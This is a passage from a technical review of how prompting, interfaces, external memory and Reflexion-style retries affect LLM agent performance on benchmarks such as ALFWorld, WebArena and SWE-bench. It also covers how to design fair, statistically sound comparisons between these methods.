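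The plan also has to contain the right information. Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the 18 freezing and melting tasks, though it often earned partial credit. A typical plan for melting included the step of changing the substance to a liquid, which only repeats the task, and never mentioned applying heat. Searching through many candidate plans used up to 42 extra calls per episode and did not fix this. Its success rate was lower than the single plan's in all nine combinations. Telling the planner to name the required operation raised GPT-4o's success on such tasks by up to 16.7 points, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 5.6 points with the single-plan method, because the smaller model could not turn the added rule into a correctly ordered plan.

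### Changing what a web agent sees

For web tasks, changes to the interface can matter more than the wording of the thoughts. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked with WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated shops, forums, maps and software-development sites. They removed commands that the model misused, such as hovering and scrolling, loaded each page in full, and stripped repeated labels from the page text. The model could mark the parts of a page worth keeping for later steps and write a branching plan. When it started a new branch, the program dropped the steps that belonged to earlier plans.

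With GPT-4 Turbo, these changes together raised the success rate from 16.5% to 43.1%, without any example runs in the prompt. The reported rate for Agent Workflow Memory, which summarises past runs as reusable workflows, was 35.5%. The comparison was not controlled, because Yang and colleagues copied that figure from the other method's technical report, and that method ran on GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 Turbo. AgentOccam also has a small memory within each task, because its plan and saved page excerpts remain after the program drops other text. It is therefore not purely prompt-only, but unlike Agent Workflow Memory, it carries nothing over from one task to the next.

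A plain agent on the same benchmark gained 26.6 points from a better interface. A developer who adds a memory store to such a weak baseline may therefore credit the store with gains that a better interface could have produced without it. Yang and colleagues did not test whether workflows would have improved AgentOccam further.

With SteP, a set of 14 strategies that people had written for WebArena, AgentOccam's overall score fell from 43.1% to 41.1%. Its score rose by 5.9 points on shopping tasks but fell by 10.4 points on tasks in the Reddit-like forum. Advice that is correct in general can still mislead an agent that already knows what to do. In one forum task, the agent was given a strategy for finding the full list of forums under "Alphabetical", and it repeatedly left the right forum to go there.

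### Where newer models stand

Most of the backbone models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model needs. Kumar and colleagues ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 with both ReAct and ReflAct prompts, and it came close to the maximum score on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Another agent without memory scored about 94% on ALFWorld in 2026. So few failures remain on these benchmarks that neither a better prompt nor external memory can raise the success rate much.

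Sonnet had more room to improve in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent moves square by square and sees only part of the map. Kumar and colleagues gave Sonnet a hand-built helper program that tracked what the agent had seen and estimated where hidden objects might be. The agent could query the program before acting. The program helped substantially in BabyAI, but it made Sonnet only slightly more efficient in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

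They also separated the helper's two functions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A plain record of what the agent had seen, a form of in-episode memory, helped in some settings. Adding estimates of unseen objects' possible locations consistently helped more. The record mostly repeated the transcript, while the estimates drew on knowledge of how the simulator places objects.

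In one of Sonnet's few failures in ALFWorld, the agent had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Using ReAct and a program that only checked whether commands were valid, Sonnet used all 30 of its actions searching the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers. Some of those places can never contain an egg at the start of a game. When the helper supplied a list of places where an egg could be at the start, the agent worked through it and found the egg. A developer who knows the game engine could put such a list in the fixed prompt, but otherwise the agent would have to learn it from earlier episodes.

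## Setting up a fair comparison

To test a memory store, a developer runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the store and changes nothing else. In practice, other things often change too. A new memory method may come with a better prompt, a stronger search model, more text for the model to read or extra attempts, and any of these can raise the success rate even if the store is useless. The table lists the controls a fair test needs and the rival explanation each one rules out.

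| Control | What could otherwise explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Keep the backbone model, prompt, tools and step limit the same | A better model or interface |
| Give the no-memory baseline the best available prompt | Lessons that only make up for a poor prompt |
| Add a baseline that retrieves raw past runs | Access to old runs, whatever the method does with them |
| Allow the same number of tokens and attempts | More computation or more tries |
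| Repeat every run | Luck |
| Build the store from training tasks only and freeze it before the test, or declare an online stream | Information from the test tasks |
| Use only success labels that will exist in real use | Grading that the agent won't get later |

### Changing one thing at a time

*MemDelta* (Kuan Wang, 2026) shows how a comparison can go wrong. On 88 LongMemEval questions, the memory system Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from conversations, scored 72.7%, while a plain search of the raw conversations scored 61.4%. The search used MiniLM, a small embedding model. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. When Wang replaced MiniLM with an OpenAI embedding model and left the rest of the code unchanged, the plain search scored 73.9%. Mem0 already used an OpenAI embedding model, so most of its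 11-point lead came from better search.

The result can also depend on the backbone model. When Kuan Wang compared searching the conversations with putting all of them in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well either way, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the full text, and Claude Sonnet did far worse with it. A developer should therefore run the comparison on the model the agent will use.

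Another useful control is irrelevant text. Kuan Wang gave GPT-4o-mini about 5,000 tokens of randomly chosen passages, and it answered 3.2% of the questions, compared with 2.2% with no passages and 47.2% with retrieved ones. The benefit therefore came from the passages' content. For an agent, the equivalent is a set of lessons from unrelated tasks. If they help as much as the relevant ones, the agent isn't learning from its experience.

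The no-memory baseline's prompt needs as much work as the memory method received. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rightly compares against the same agent with nothing added to its prompt or files, but that agent uses each benchmark's standard ReAct instruction. A developer can check whether a better prompt would match the memory method by copying the most useful lessons from memory into the fixed prompt by hand. If it does, the agent doesn't need the memory store for those tasks.

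Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, a memory system that lets the agent open the past run behind each stored lesson. They compared it with a version that had the same lessons but lacked both access to the runs and the instruction to check lessons against their sources. WikiTrace scored higher even when the agent opened no past run, so the instruction may explain part of the difference.

### Comparing with raw past runs

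Building a store of lessons means keeping past runs and distilling them into something shorter, and a comparison with a no-memory baseline can't separate the effects of these two steps. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a simple baseline for agent tasks, which finds the past tasks with the most similar descriptions and puts their transcripts in the prompt. If distilled lessons beat the agent without memory but not the retrieved transcripts, it was worth keeping the runs but not distilling them.

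*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses a stricter design. A ranking program picks one past run for each test task. The agent then receives nothing, the full record of that run, or a short note written from it. The note covers the general workflow, the values the agent has to look up again, the conditions under which the advice applies, and a final check. Because both memory versions start from the same run, better retrieval can't explain a difference between them.

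### Equal attempts and equal retrieval

Extra attempts help even without memory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing reported software problems. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A method that retries up to five times with stored notes should therefore be compared with an agent that retries up to five times without them.

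Methods with the same token limit can still give the model different amounts of text. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) set a limit of 2,048 tokens for several kinds of memory. One version filled leftover space with part of another memory and averaged 2,004 tokens, while another generally included only whole memories and averaged about 1,500. Researchers should report both the limit and the amount of text the model received.

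Many papers instead retrieve the same number of entries, k, from every store. But an entry can be a single sentence or the summary of a whole session, so the same k can mean a few hundred tokens or tens of thousands. He and colleagues use a measure called Retrieval Scope:

Retrieval Scope = tokens of stored text that the model reads ÷ tokens in the searchable store

He and colleagues adjust k for each system so that its scope is roughly similar to that of the other systems and at least about as large as that of a single search of the raw record. Any entries the model reads while deciding what to retrieve count toward its scope, even if they never reach the final prompt. A few systems store so little that this adjustment would leave them almost no entries, so the researchers fix k for those instead.

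Retrieval Scope is the fraction of a system's own store that the model reads, so it is an imperfect measure for comparing systems when one store is much smaller than another. At a scope of 5%, the model reads 5,000 tokens from a raw record of 100,000, but only 500 from a summary of 10,000. The safest approach is to compare the systems both at equal scope and at an equal number of tokens read.

### Training tasks and success labels

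In each of three trials, Lee and colleagues built every method's memory store from the same no-memory runs on the training tasks, then made it read-only for the test. For ALFWorld, they used 50 training games and tested on 101 games in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones.

The split between training and test tasks determines what kind of learning the test can detect. In the retail part of τ³-Bench, Lee and colleagues put customers with several tasks in both sets, so an agent with a memory store could benefit from facts about returning customers. That is reasonable for a shop with many regulars, but it is a weaker test of how the agent would handle new customers.

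The alternative is an online stream, in which the store keeps growing as the agent works through the test. This is closer to how many agents would use memory, and it is fair if the researchers declare it and add each task's record to the store only after the agent finishes that task. Early tasks get little help because the store is nearly empty. Task order also affects the results, so the researchers should run the test in several orders.

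Success labels can give memory an unrealistic advantage. Lee and colleagues gave every memory-building method the true outcome of each training run, although two of the methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, normally rely on a language model's judgement. A benchmark can supply true labels through automatic checks, but a customer-service agent often gets no feedback on whether it handled a refund correctly. True labels on training runs are fine if the developer will have graded examples, but in an online stream of tasks they give the agent feedback that it may not get in use. Repeating the test with a language model's judgements instead shows how much a method depends on true labels.

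Testing every method under the same conditions can also weaken one of them. ExpeL normally learns by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task. Lee and colleagues let each method read one run per training task, so ExpeL had no such pairs and learned only from successes. Its score is for this adapted version of the method.

### Gain and Regression

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory and 82 with it. Memory may have added two successes and caused no new failures, or it may have added eight successes and caused six new failures. The overall score is the same either way, but in the second case the developer would want to fix whatever caused the six failures.

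Lee and colleagues separate the two effects. For task i, let Bᵢ be 1 if the agent solves it in most of three runs without memory, and 0 otherwise. Let Mᵢₜ be 1 if the agent solves it with memory in trial t. Then:

Gain = Pr(Mᵢₜ = 1 | Bᵢ = 0)

Regression = Pr(Mᵢₜ = 0 | Bᵢ = 1)

Gain is the rate of success with memory on tasks that the agent fails without it, and Regression is the rate of failure with memory on tasks that it solves without it. In the example with eight new successes and six new failures, Gain is 8/20, or 40%, and Regression is 6/80, or 7.5%. If s is the share of tasks with Bᵢ = 1, memory changes that share by:

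(1 − s) × Gain − s × Regression = 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.02

The better the agent already is, the less Regression it takes to cancel out a given Gain. When s is 80%, a Regression of 10% cancels out a Gain of 40%. When s is 95%, a Regression of only 2.1% cancels out the same Gain.

A strong agent also leaves few tasks on which to measure Gain. Lee and colleagues had ten such tasks out of 235 in ALFWorld and six out of 76 in the retail test, where a single task changes Gain by 17 points. Researchers should therefore report the counts along with the rates.

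He et al. make a similar split, but they compare the memory system with a search of the raw record. Their "memory benefit" covers questions that only the memory system answers correctly, and their "memory tax" covers questions that only the search answers correctly.

### Rerunning the agent without memory

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next even when nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose that, of the 100 tasks, the agent always solves 68, never solves eight, and has an even chance on the other 24. On average, it solves 80 in a first run. In a second run, it will fail an average of six of the 12 even-chance tasks it solved the first time, and solve an average of six of the 12 it failed. A researcher would measure a Gain of 30% and a Regression of 7.5%, even though the agent had no memory in either run.

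If these figures describe the agent in the earlier example, chance would produce all six of its new failures and six of its eight new successes. If the agent gave the same result every time, the store would be responsible for all 14 changes. Only rerunning the agent without memory can show which is true. Lee and colleagues ran three more trials without memory and scored them against the same Bᵢ. The resulting rates of new failures and new successes are the floor, and a memory's real effect is the difference between its own rates and the floor. The floor was not small, since the agent without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously been counted as solving.

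Unstable tasks are common. The DeepSWE-preview agent solved 15.5% of its tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% at least once, so the outcome varied on about 37% of them. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero doesn't eliminate this variation. At that setting, Bjarnason and colleagues saw two runs of another agent produce the same first 93 tokens and then diverge. One run planned to search for a particular piece of code and ultimately failed, while the other planned to check the source code more broadly and succeeded.

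The standard deviation between whole runs was typically about 1.5 points. The number of runs that each version needs is roughly:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is that standard deviation, and δ is the difference we want an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

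### How large a difference has to be

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so another equally good set of tasks might still have favoured the other method.

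The comparison of StateAct and AutoGuide, at 77% and 79% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, shows how much this matters. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.77 × 0.23/134 + 0.79 × 0.21/134) = 0.051

AutoGuide is two points ahead of StateAct, but the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 points in StateAct's favour to 12 in AutoGuide's.

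Researchers who have the result of each task can do better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences question by question, since two methods often find the same questions hard. With b new successes and c new failures on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For eight new successes and six new failures on 100 tasks, this gives 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 if the two runs are treated as independent. McNemar's test uses the same information and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 14 changed tasks at least as unevenly, which is 79% for a split of eight to six. A split of 12 to two would be significant at the 5% level, but 11 to three would not quite be.

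Using pairing and averaging together makes smaller differences between models detectable. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Sida Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if each is run once and the results are unpaired. With both pairing and averaging, two to four points can be enough.

### Picking the best of many methods

Choosing the winner after seeing the scores adds a further bias. Wang and colleagues' benchmark EvoMemBench includes a test of 15 memory methods on 200 tool-use tasks. Suppose that all 15 had a true success rate of 40%. The standard error of each score would be:

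√(0.4 × 0.6/200) = 0.035

The highest of 15 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The best method would therefore score about six points (1.74 × 3.5) above its true rate by chance alone.

This calculation assumes that the methods' errors are independent, but Wang and colleagues ran all 15 methods on the same tasks and backbone model, so the scores are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the bonus would shrink to about four points. The best method beat the baseline by 7.8 to 14.5 points in that test, so even its smallest lead is slightly larger than the six-point bonus calculated for independent errors.

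The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and measure its score on another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies this bias in randomised experiments, and in its simulations, splitting the data this way brought the bias close to zero. However, the final score is less precise because it is measured on fewer tasks. Using 100 tasks for choosing and 100 for measuring, rather than all 200 for both, raises its standard error from 3.5 to 4.9 points.

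Researchers who want to test every method can use a stricter significance threshold. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* combines McNemar's test with the Holm correction. Under this correction, with 15 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one misses its threshold. The same bias arises when a researcher runs one method several times and reports the best run, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against. Reporting the best of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points raises the score by 1.7 points on average.

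### Counting the cost of building the store

A memory store can look cheaper than it is if researchers count only what the agent reads from it and leave out the cost of building it. In Kuan Wang's tests, Mem0 made over 1,000 calls to a language model to process each conversation history, which took about two hours and cost at least $0.50. The plain search made no such calls. Mem0 did about as well as the search did with the better embedding model, but cost 50 times as much.

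The cost per task is:

(cost of building the store) / (number of tasks that use it) + (cost of reading and answering)

LongMemEval has one question per conversation history, so the full $0.50 cost of building the store is assigned to that question. If 25 questions shared the history, the building cost would be $0.02 per question. A cost comparison should therefore state how many tasks will use the store, and that number should match the intended use.

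He and colleagues count all the tokens that a model reads or writes, both while building the store and while answering. They also report the running time, the number of model calls and the size of the store. If an agent learns from past runs, those training runs also add to its resource use, unless the agent would have done that work anyway.

A method can also look better designed than another because it used more compute to build its memory. To check whether this explained WikiTrace's lead, Lee and colleagues ran AWM's builder nine times over the training runs, and those of ExpeL and ReasoningBank three times. WikiTrace still had the highest average score, so its lead probably didn't come from using more compute to build memory.

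## Retrying a failed task with stored reflections

An external memory can be as small as a few sentences about why the last attempt failed. Reflexion, the best-known method of this kind, saves such a note after each failure and puts it in the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. The agent gets both a note and another try, and later experiments have tested which of the two helps.

### How Reflexion works

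Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The agent attempts the task. In ALFWorld, it is an ordinary ReAct agent.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. This can be an automatic check, a hand-written rule or a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the transcript, the outcome and any earlier reflections, and writes what went wrong and what to do differently.
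4. The program saves this reflection. The store usually holds only the latest one to three, so that the prompt stays short.
5. The program resets the environment, and the agent starts again with the reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The model's weights never change.

In one ALFWorld run, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. The diagnosis is doubtful, since the order of the search wasn't the problem. But the agent only needed the lamp's location. The first transcript already contained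 that location, so a better prompt might have prevented the failure.

### The original results

Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 agent on ALFWorld and stopped an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating a command with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts. The comparison controls for the number of attempts, because the agent without reflections could also reset and try again. That agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower.

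The coding experiments lacked that control. They compared Reflexion with one piece of code from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The LeetCode score doubled, but only from three to six of 40 problems. The loss on MBPP Python came from bad unit tests, which the model wrote itself to check its code. Of the MBPP programs that passed these tests, 16% were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that failed, 59% were correct, and the model then had to explain a mistake it hadn't made.

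Shinn and colleagues tested the method on the 50 Rust problems, removing one part at a time. With tests but no written reflection, the agent solved 30 problems, the same as GPT-4 alone. With reflection but no tests, it solved 26, because it couldn't tell when to stop and damaged code that already worked. With both, it solved 34. This suggests that written reflection helps, though the gain over tests alone was only four problems.

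Reflexion did not help Starchat-beta, a small, weak open model, which solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without it. *R³L* (2026) trains models to reflect and retry. Before that training, second attempts earned hardly more reward than first attempts in most set-ups, including one with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

Reflexion also failed on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four attempts at each of 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They attribute the failure to the variety of searches the shop requires.

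### Three possible sources of improvement

A Reflexion agent may do better because it gets more attempts, because it is told that the last attempt failed, or because the reflection contains useful advice. Testing each explanation requires a separate comparison.

| Compare | With | To measure the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Several attempts with nothing carried over | More attempts |
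| Several attempts with nothing carried over | The same number, with a notice that the last one failed | Knowing about the failure |
| Attempts with only that notice | Attempts with the written reflection | The reflection's content |
| Attempts with the failed transcript in the prompt | Attempts with the reflection as well | Analysing the failure, beyond having a record of it |

More attempts alone can help a great deal, as they did for the DeepSWE-preview coding agent. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

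1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4%, this gives 88% after five attempts. The agent reached only 52.9%, because its chance of success varied widely between tasks and it hardly ever solved some of them. A useful reflection would have to help with those tasks, since retrying alone eventually solves many of the others.

Even plain retrying needs some signal of success to determine when to stop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this signal matters by having models review and revise their answers, first with the correct answer used to decide when to stop and then without it. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the signal, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it. On commonsense questions, it rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the signal and fell to 41.8% without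 it.

The signal prevents the model from changing correct answers, so the score cannot fall. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more maths answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on correct answers this way. The criticism applies to Reflexion's tests on HotPotQA, where the program graded every attempt. HotPotQA is a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The criticism applies less to the coding tests, where the model wrote its own checks.

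Knowing that an answer is wrong can help by itself. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them retry the ones they missed. All nine improved significantly when they were told only that their answer was wrong, which on a multiple-choice question rules out one option. Explanations and step-by-step instructions helped more, but the models wrote those after seeing the correct answer, which an agent that has just failed a real task does not have. The researchers blanked out the answer, but the remaining text could still point to it.

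Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, used a more open task, in which they had eight models write new trick questions that met a set of rules. Asking for replacements for the failed questions without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. The third kind, explaining the error, did somewhat better overall, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. Models sometimes broke a rule again after describing it. When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance.

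Following correct advice may not be enough to solve a task either. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. When the prompt pointed out one wrong connection, GPT-4 fixed it in 94% of cases, but its overall success rate did not change. Fixing one error can leave others in place or create new ones, and so can a reflection that corrects one step of a long plan.

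### Reflexion against plain retrying

In coding, plain retrying was hard to outperform. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reran several agents on HumanEval and added simple alternatives that called GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when its code passed the example tests. One alternative, called warming, raised the temperature with each retry to make the attempts more varied. The results are averages over five runs.

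| Method (all with GPT-4) | Problems solved (%) | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Plain retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |

Reflexion's 11-point lead over GPT-4 had disappeared. This doesn't prove that its reflections were useless, because the retry agents used the example tests that came with each problem, while Reflexion generated its own tests and had at most two iterations. Kapoor and colleagues add that reflection might still help on harder programming tasks. But a developer who only wanted the problems solved would have done better with plain retries, at a lower cost.

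*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) compared methods much more cleanly, giving each the same failed first attempt and up to five more tries. It used WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts, with 95% intervals for the differences in percentage points.

| Environment | Backbone model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference |
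|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) |

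Reflexion did better in four of the six settings, but only the 16-point gain is clearly more than chance. That gain would remain significant after correcting for all 18 comparisons in the experiment. It came on WebShop, where Reflexion had failed in 2023, so the benchmark doesn't rule out learning from failure. GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with Reflexion in both environments. Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not tokens, and writing reflections takes extra model calls.

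Either agent can do better on a given WebShop request. On one request, the plain agent happened to try a different product on its second attempt and succeeded, while the Reflexion agent failed all six times. On another, the plain agent failed all six times and the Reflexion agent succeeded on its third attempt. An agent can rarely tell from a failed run exactly what would have worked, so a mistaken reflection can make it repeat a wrong approach when starting fresh might have led it to a different one.

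Bai and colleagues tested this by hiding the reflections from GPT-4o-mini on some or all of its retries. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, it solved 76.1% when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did, a difference of two tasks. Plain retrying had also reached about 75% in the original experiment with GPT-3, so the gap narrowed because reflections helped less. On HotPotQA, it solved 49% of the questions with reflections and 50% without. Shinn and colleagues had reported that plain retries on HotPotQA recovered no failed questions, but in this test plain retries recovered 14 out of 64.

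The agents with and without reflections had similar ALFWorld totals but differed on many individual tasks. With reflections, the agent solved 15 tasks that the plain agent failed, but failed 13 that the plain agent solved. Hiding the reflections on a random quarter of the retries gave the highest score, 81.3%, but its lead over always showing them was within the margin of error. Mixing retries with and without reflections is therefore worth testing, although this experiment can't establish the best proportion.

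Reflections also made the agent less likely to repeat itself. In the ALFWorld runs with partial hiding, the agent exactly repeated an earlier sequence of actions in about 11% of retries when it saw the reflections and 38% when it didn't. No exact repeat succeeded, but most of the changed sequences failed too.

In Bai and colleagues' method, VEX², a model lists several strategies after each failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

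### ReflAct against Reflexion and WKM

A better prompt may remove the need for a retry. Kim and colleagues added three rounds of Reflexion to three kinds of agents in ALFWorld and the Jericho text adventures: agents with no thoughts, agents using ReAct, and agents using ReflAct, whose thoughts compare the current state with the goal. Reflexion generally raised success rates, except for the Llama agents with no thoughts or ReAct in Jericho. But even after three rounds, the agents with no thoughts and those using ReAct had lower success rates than ReflAct agents had on their first attempt.

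With GPT-4o on ALFWorld, ReflAct solved 125 tasks (93.3%) on the first attempt, and adding Reflexion raised this to 127 (94.8%). Kim and colleagues call the result unprecedented, although Shinn and colleagues had reported 97% in 2023, with up to 12 attempts per task.

A developer should therefore improve the prompt before adding retries, especially since a better prompt helps on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues found something similar in a writing task where an earlier self-correction method had raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% using seven model calls. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

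Stored reflections may still help a well-prompted agent, since ReflAct and Reflexion together did better than ReflAct alone. But the experiment had no plain-retry control, so the two-task gain may have come from retrying rather than from the reflections. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is also less secure than the one for GPT-4o, because ReflAct did far worse with Llama-3.1-8B in Jung and Jung's reimplementation, and that lower score would be much easier for ReAct with reflections to beat.

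Kim and colleagues also tested WKM, a separate model fine-tuned on past runs to supply knowledge about tasks and states. It stores this knowledge in its weights, so it is an alternative to external memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding WKM improved ReAct, but the combination still performed worse than ReflAct. Replacing the agent's own thought with WKM's description of the state lowered performance. This test did not combine WKM with ReflAct, so the two might still work well together.

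Kim and colleagues tried such a combination in a related experiment, giving the agents high-level plans from MPO, another separately trained system. The plans substantially helped the agent without thoughts and the ReAct agent, but neither matched ReflAct alone. With the plans, ReflAct did slightly better on GPT-4o and slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B. Outside help is less useful when the agent already plans well, and unsuitable help can make it perform worse.

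### When reflection is practical

For stored reflections to help, the agent must be able to attempt the same task again under similar conditions. The note about the desk lamp worked because the lamp was still on desk 1. In Bai and colleagues' MiniWoB test, each retry was a new example of the same type of task, so a specific value from the last attempt could be out of date. A coding agent can more safely reuse details from earlier attempts at a bug, because the bug stays the same until the agent fixes it.

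The failure signal must also be reliable. The loop ends with a wrong result if the signal marks that result as a success, and the agent can abandon a correct result that is marked as a failure. Before adding reflections, a developer can check the signal against a sample of runs graded by people. If the only check available is the same model reviewing its own answer, Huang and colleagues' results suggest that further rounds may make the answer worse.

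Finally, resetting the task must be quick and complete. Restoring a code repository takes seconds, but an agent that has sent a customer the wrong refund can't return the conversation to its original state. Running the task in a test copy of the system first can solve this if the copy is accurate enough.

A few attempts are usually enough. *CRITIC* (2023) found that two or three rounds of correction gave most of the benefit. In *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (2025), Wu, Luo and colleagues ran Reflexion with Qwen3-32B on 60 ALFWorld tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.0% after the first round to 84.4% after the second, but only to 88.3% after the fifth. They did not test retrying without reflections, so these figures can help a developer choose how many attempts to allow but not whether to store reflections between them.

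## Getting through a long task as the transcript grows

A Reflexion agent begins each attempt with a short transcript and a few saved sentences. An agent 200 steps into a single attempt can't start afresh, and its transcript grows with every step. The program can handle this in six main ways, listed from simplest to most elaborate.

| Method | What the model still sees | What the agent can lose |
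|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every step in full | Nothing until the window is full, but details get harder to find |
| Cut the oldest text | The instructions and the latest steps | All early steps, including its own decisions |
| Hide old tool outputs | All its thoughts and actions, and recent outputs | The contents of old outputs, unless it can fetch them again |
| Summarise | The gist of early steps, and the latest ones in full | Exact names and values, and how certain a finding was |
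| Write notes to files | Whatever it wrote down and reopens | Anything it didn't write down or never reads again |
| Search an indexed store | The latest steps and the entries the search finds | Entries the search misses, and details left out of the index |

The first three methods add no external memory. Summaries, notes and indexes do, and they are worth the extra work only if they perform better than simply deleting text from the transcript.

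### Keeping everything, or only the latest part

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested how well agents perform when a task gives them more to read. It used 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The request stayed the same while the number of courses, announcements and messages grew. Claude-4.5-Opus completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material, 65.3% with 64,000 and 14.7% with 256,000. In the longer runs, agents forgot instructions, altered details and stopped searching too early.

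Transcript length doesn't explain all of this decline. More courses also mean more chances to make a mistake, and at 256,000 tokens the transcript exceeded that model's 200,000-token window, so the program had to drop the oldest text. But the score had already fallen by 31 points at 64,000 tokens, which fit in the window.

Dropping the oldest text creates extra work for the agent. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the models with the smallest windows called tools more often, largely to recover results that the program had cut. An agent can only recover information that is still in the environment, so a decision it made at step 5 is lost once the program cuts that text.

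*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) varied how much recent text an agent could see. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. A run can last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens, but the program normally sends the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. When GPT-4o mini was given 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, the agents that saw more history earned less. Each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that less history is better, but it suggests that a longer history alone wouldn't have saved the failing agents.

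Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model reached the history limit with the day it stopped making sales. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before it reached the limit, the correlation rises to 0.81. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the program had begun dropping old messages, so lost information may have contributed.

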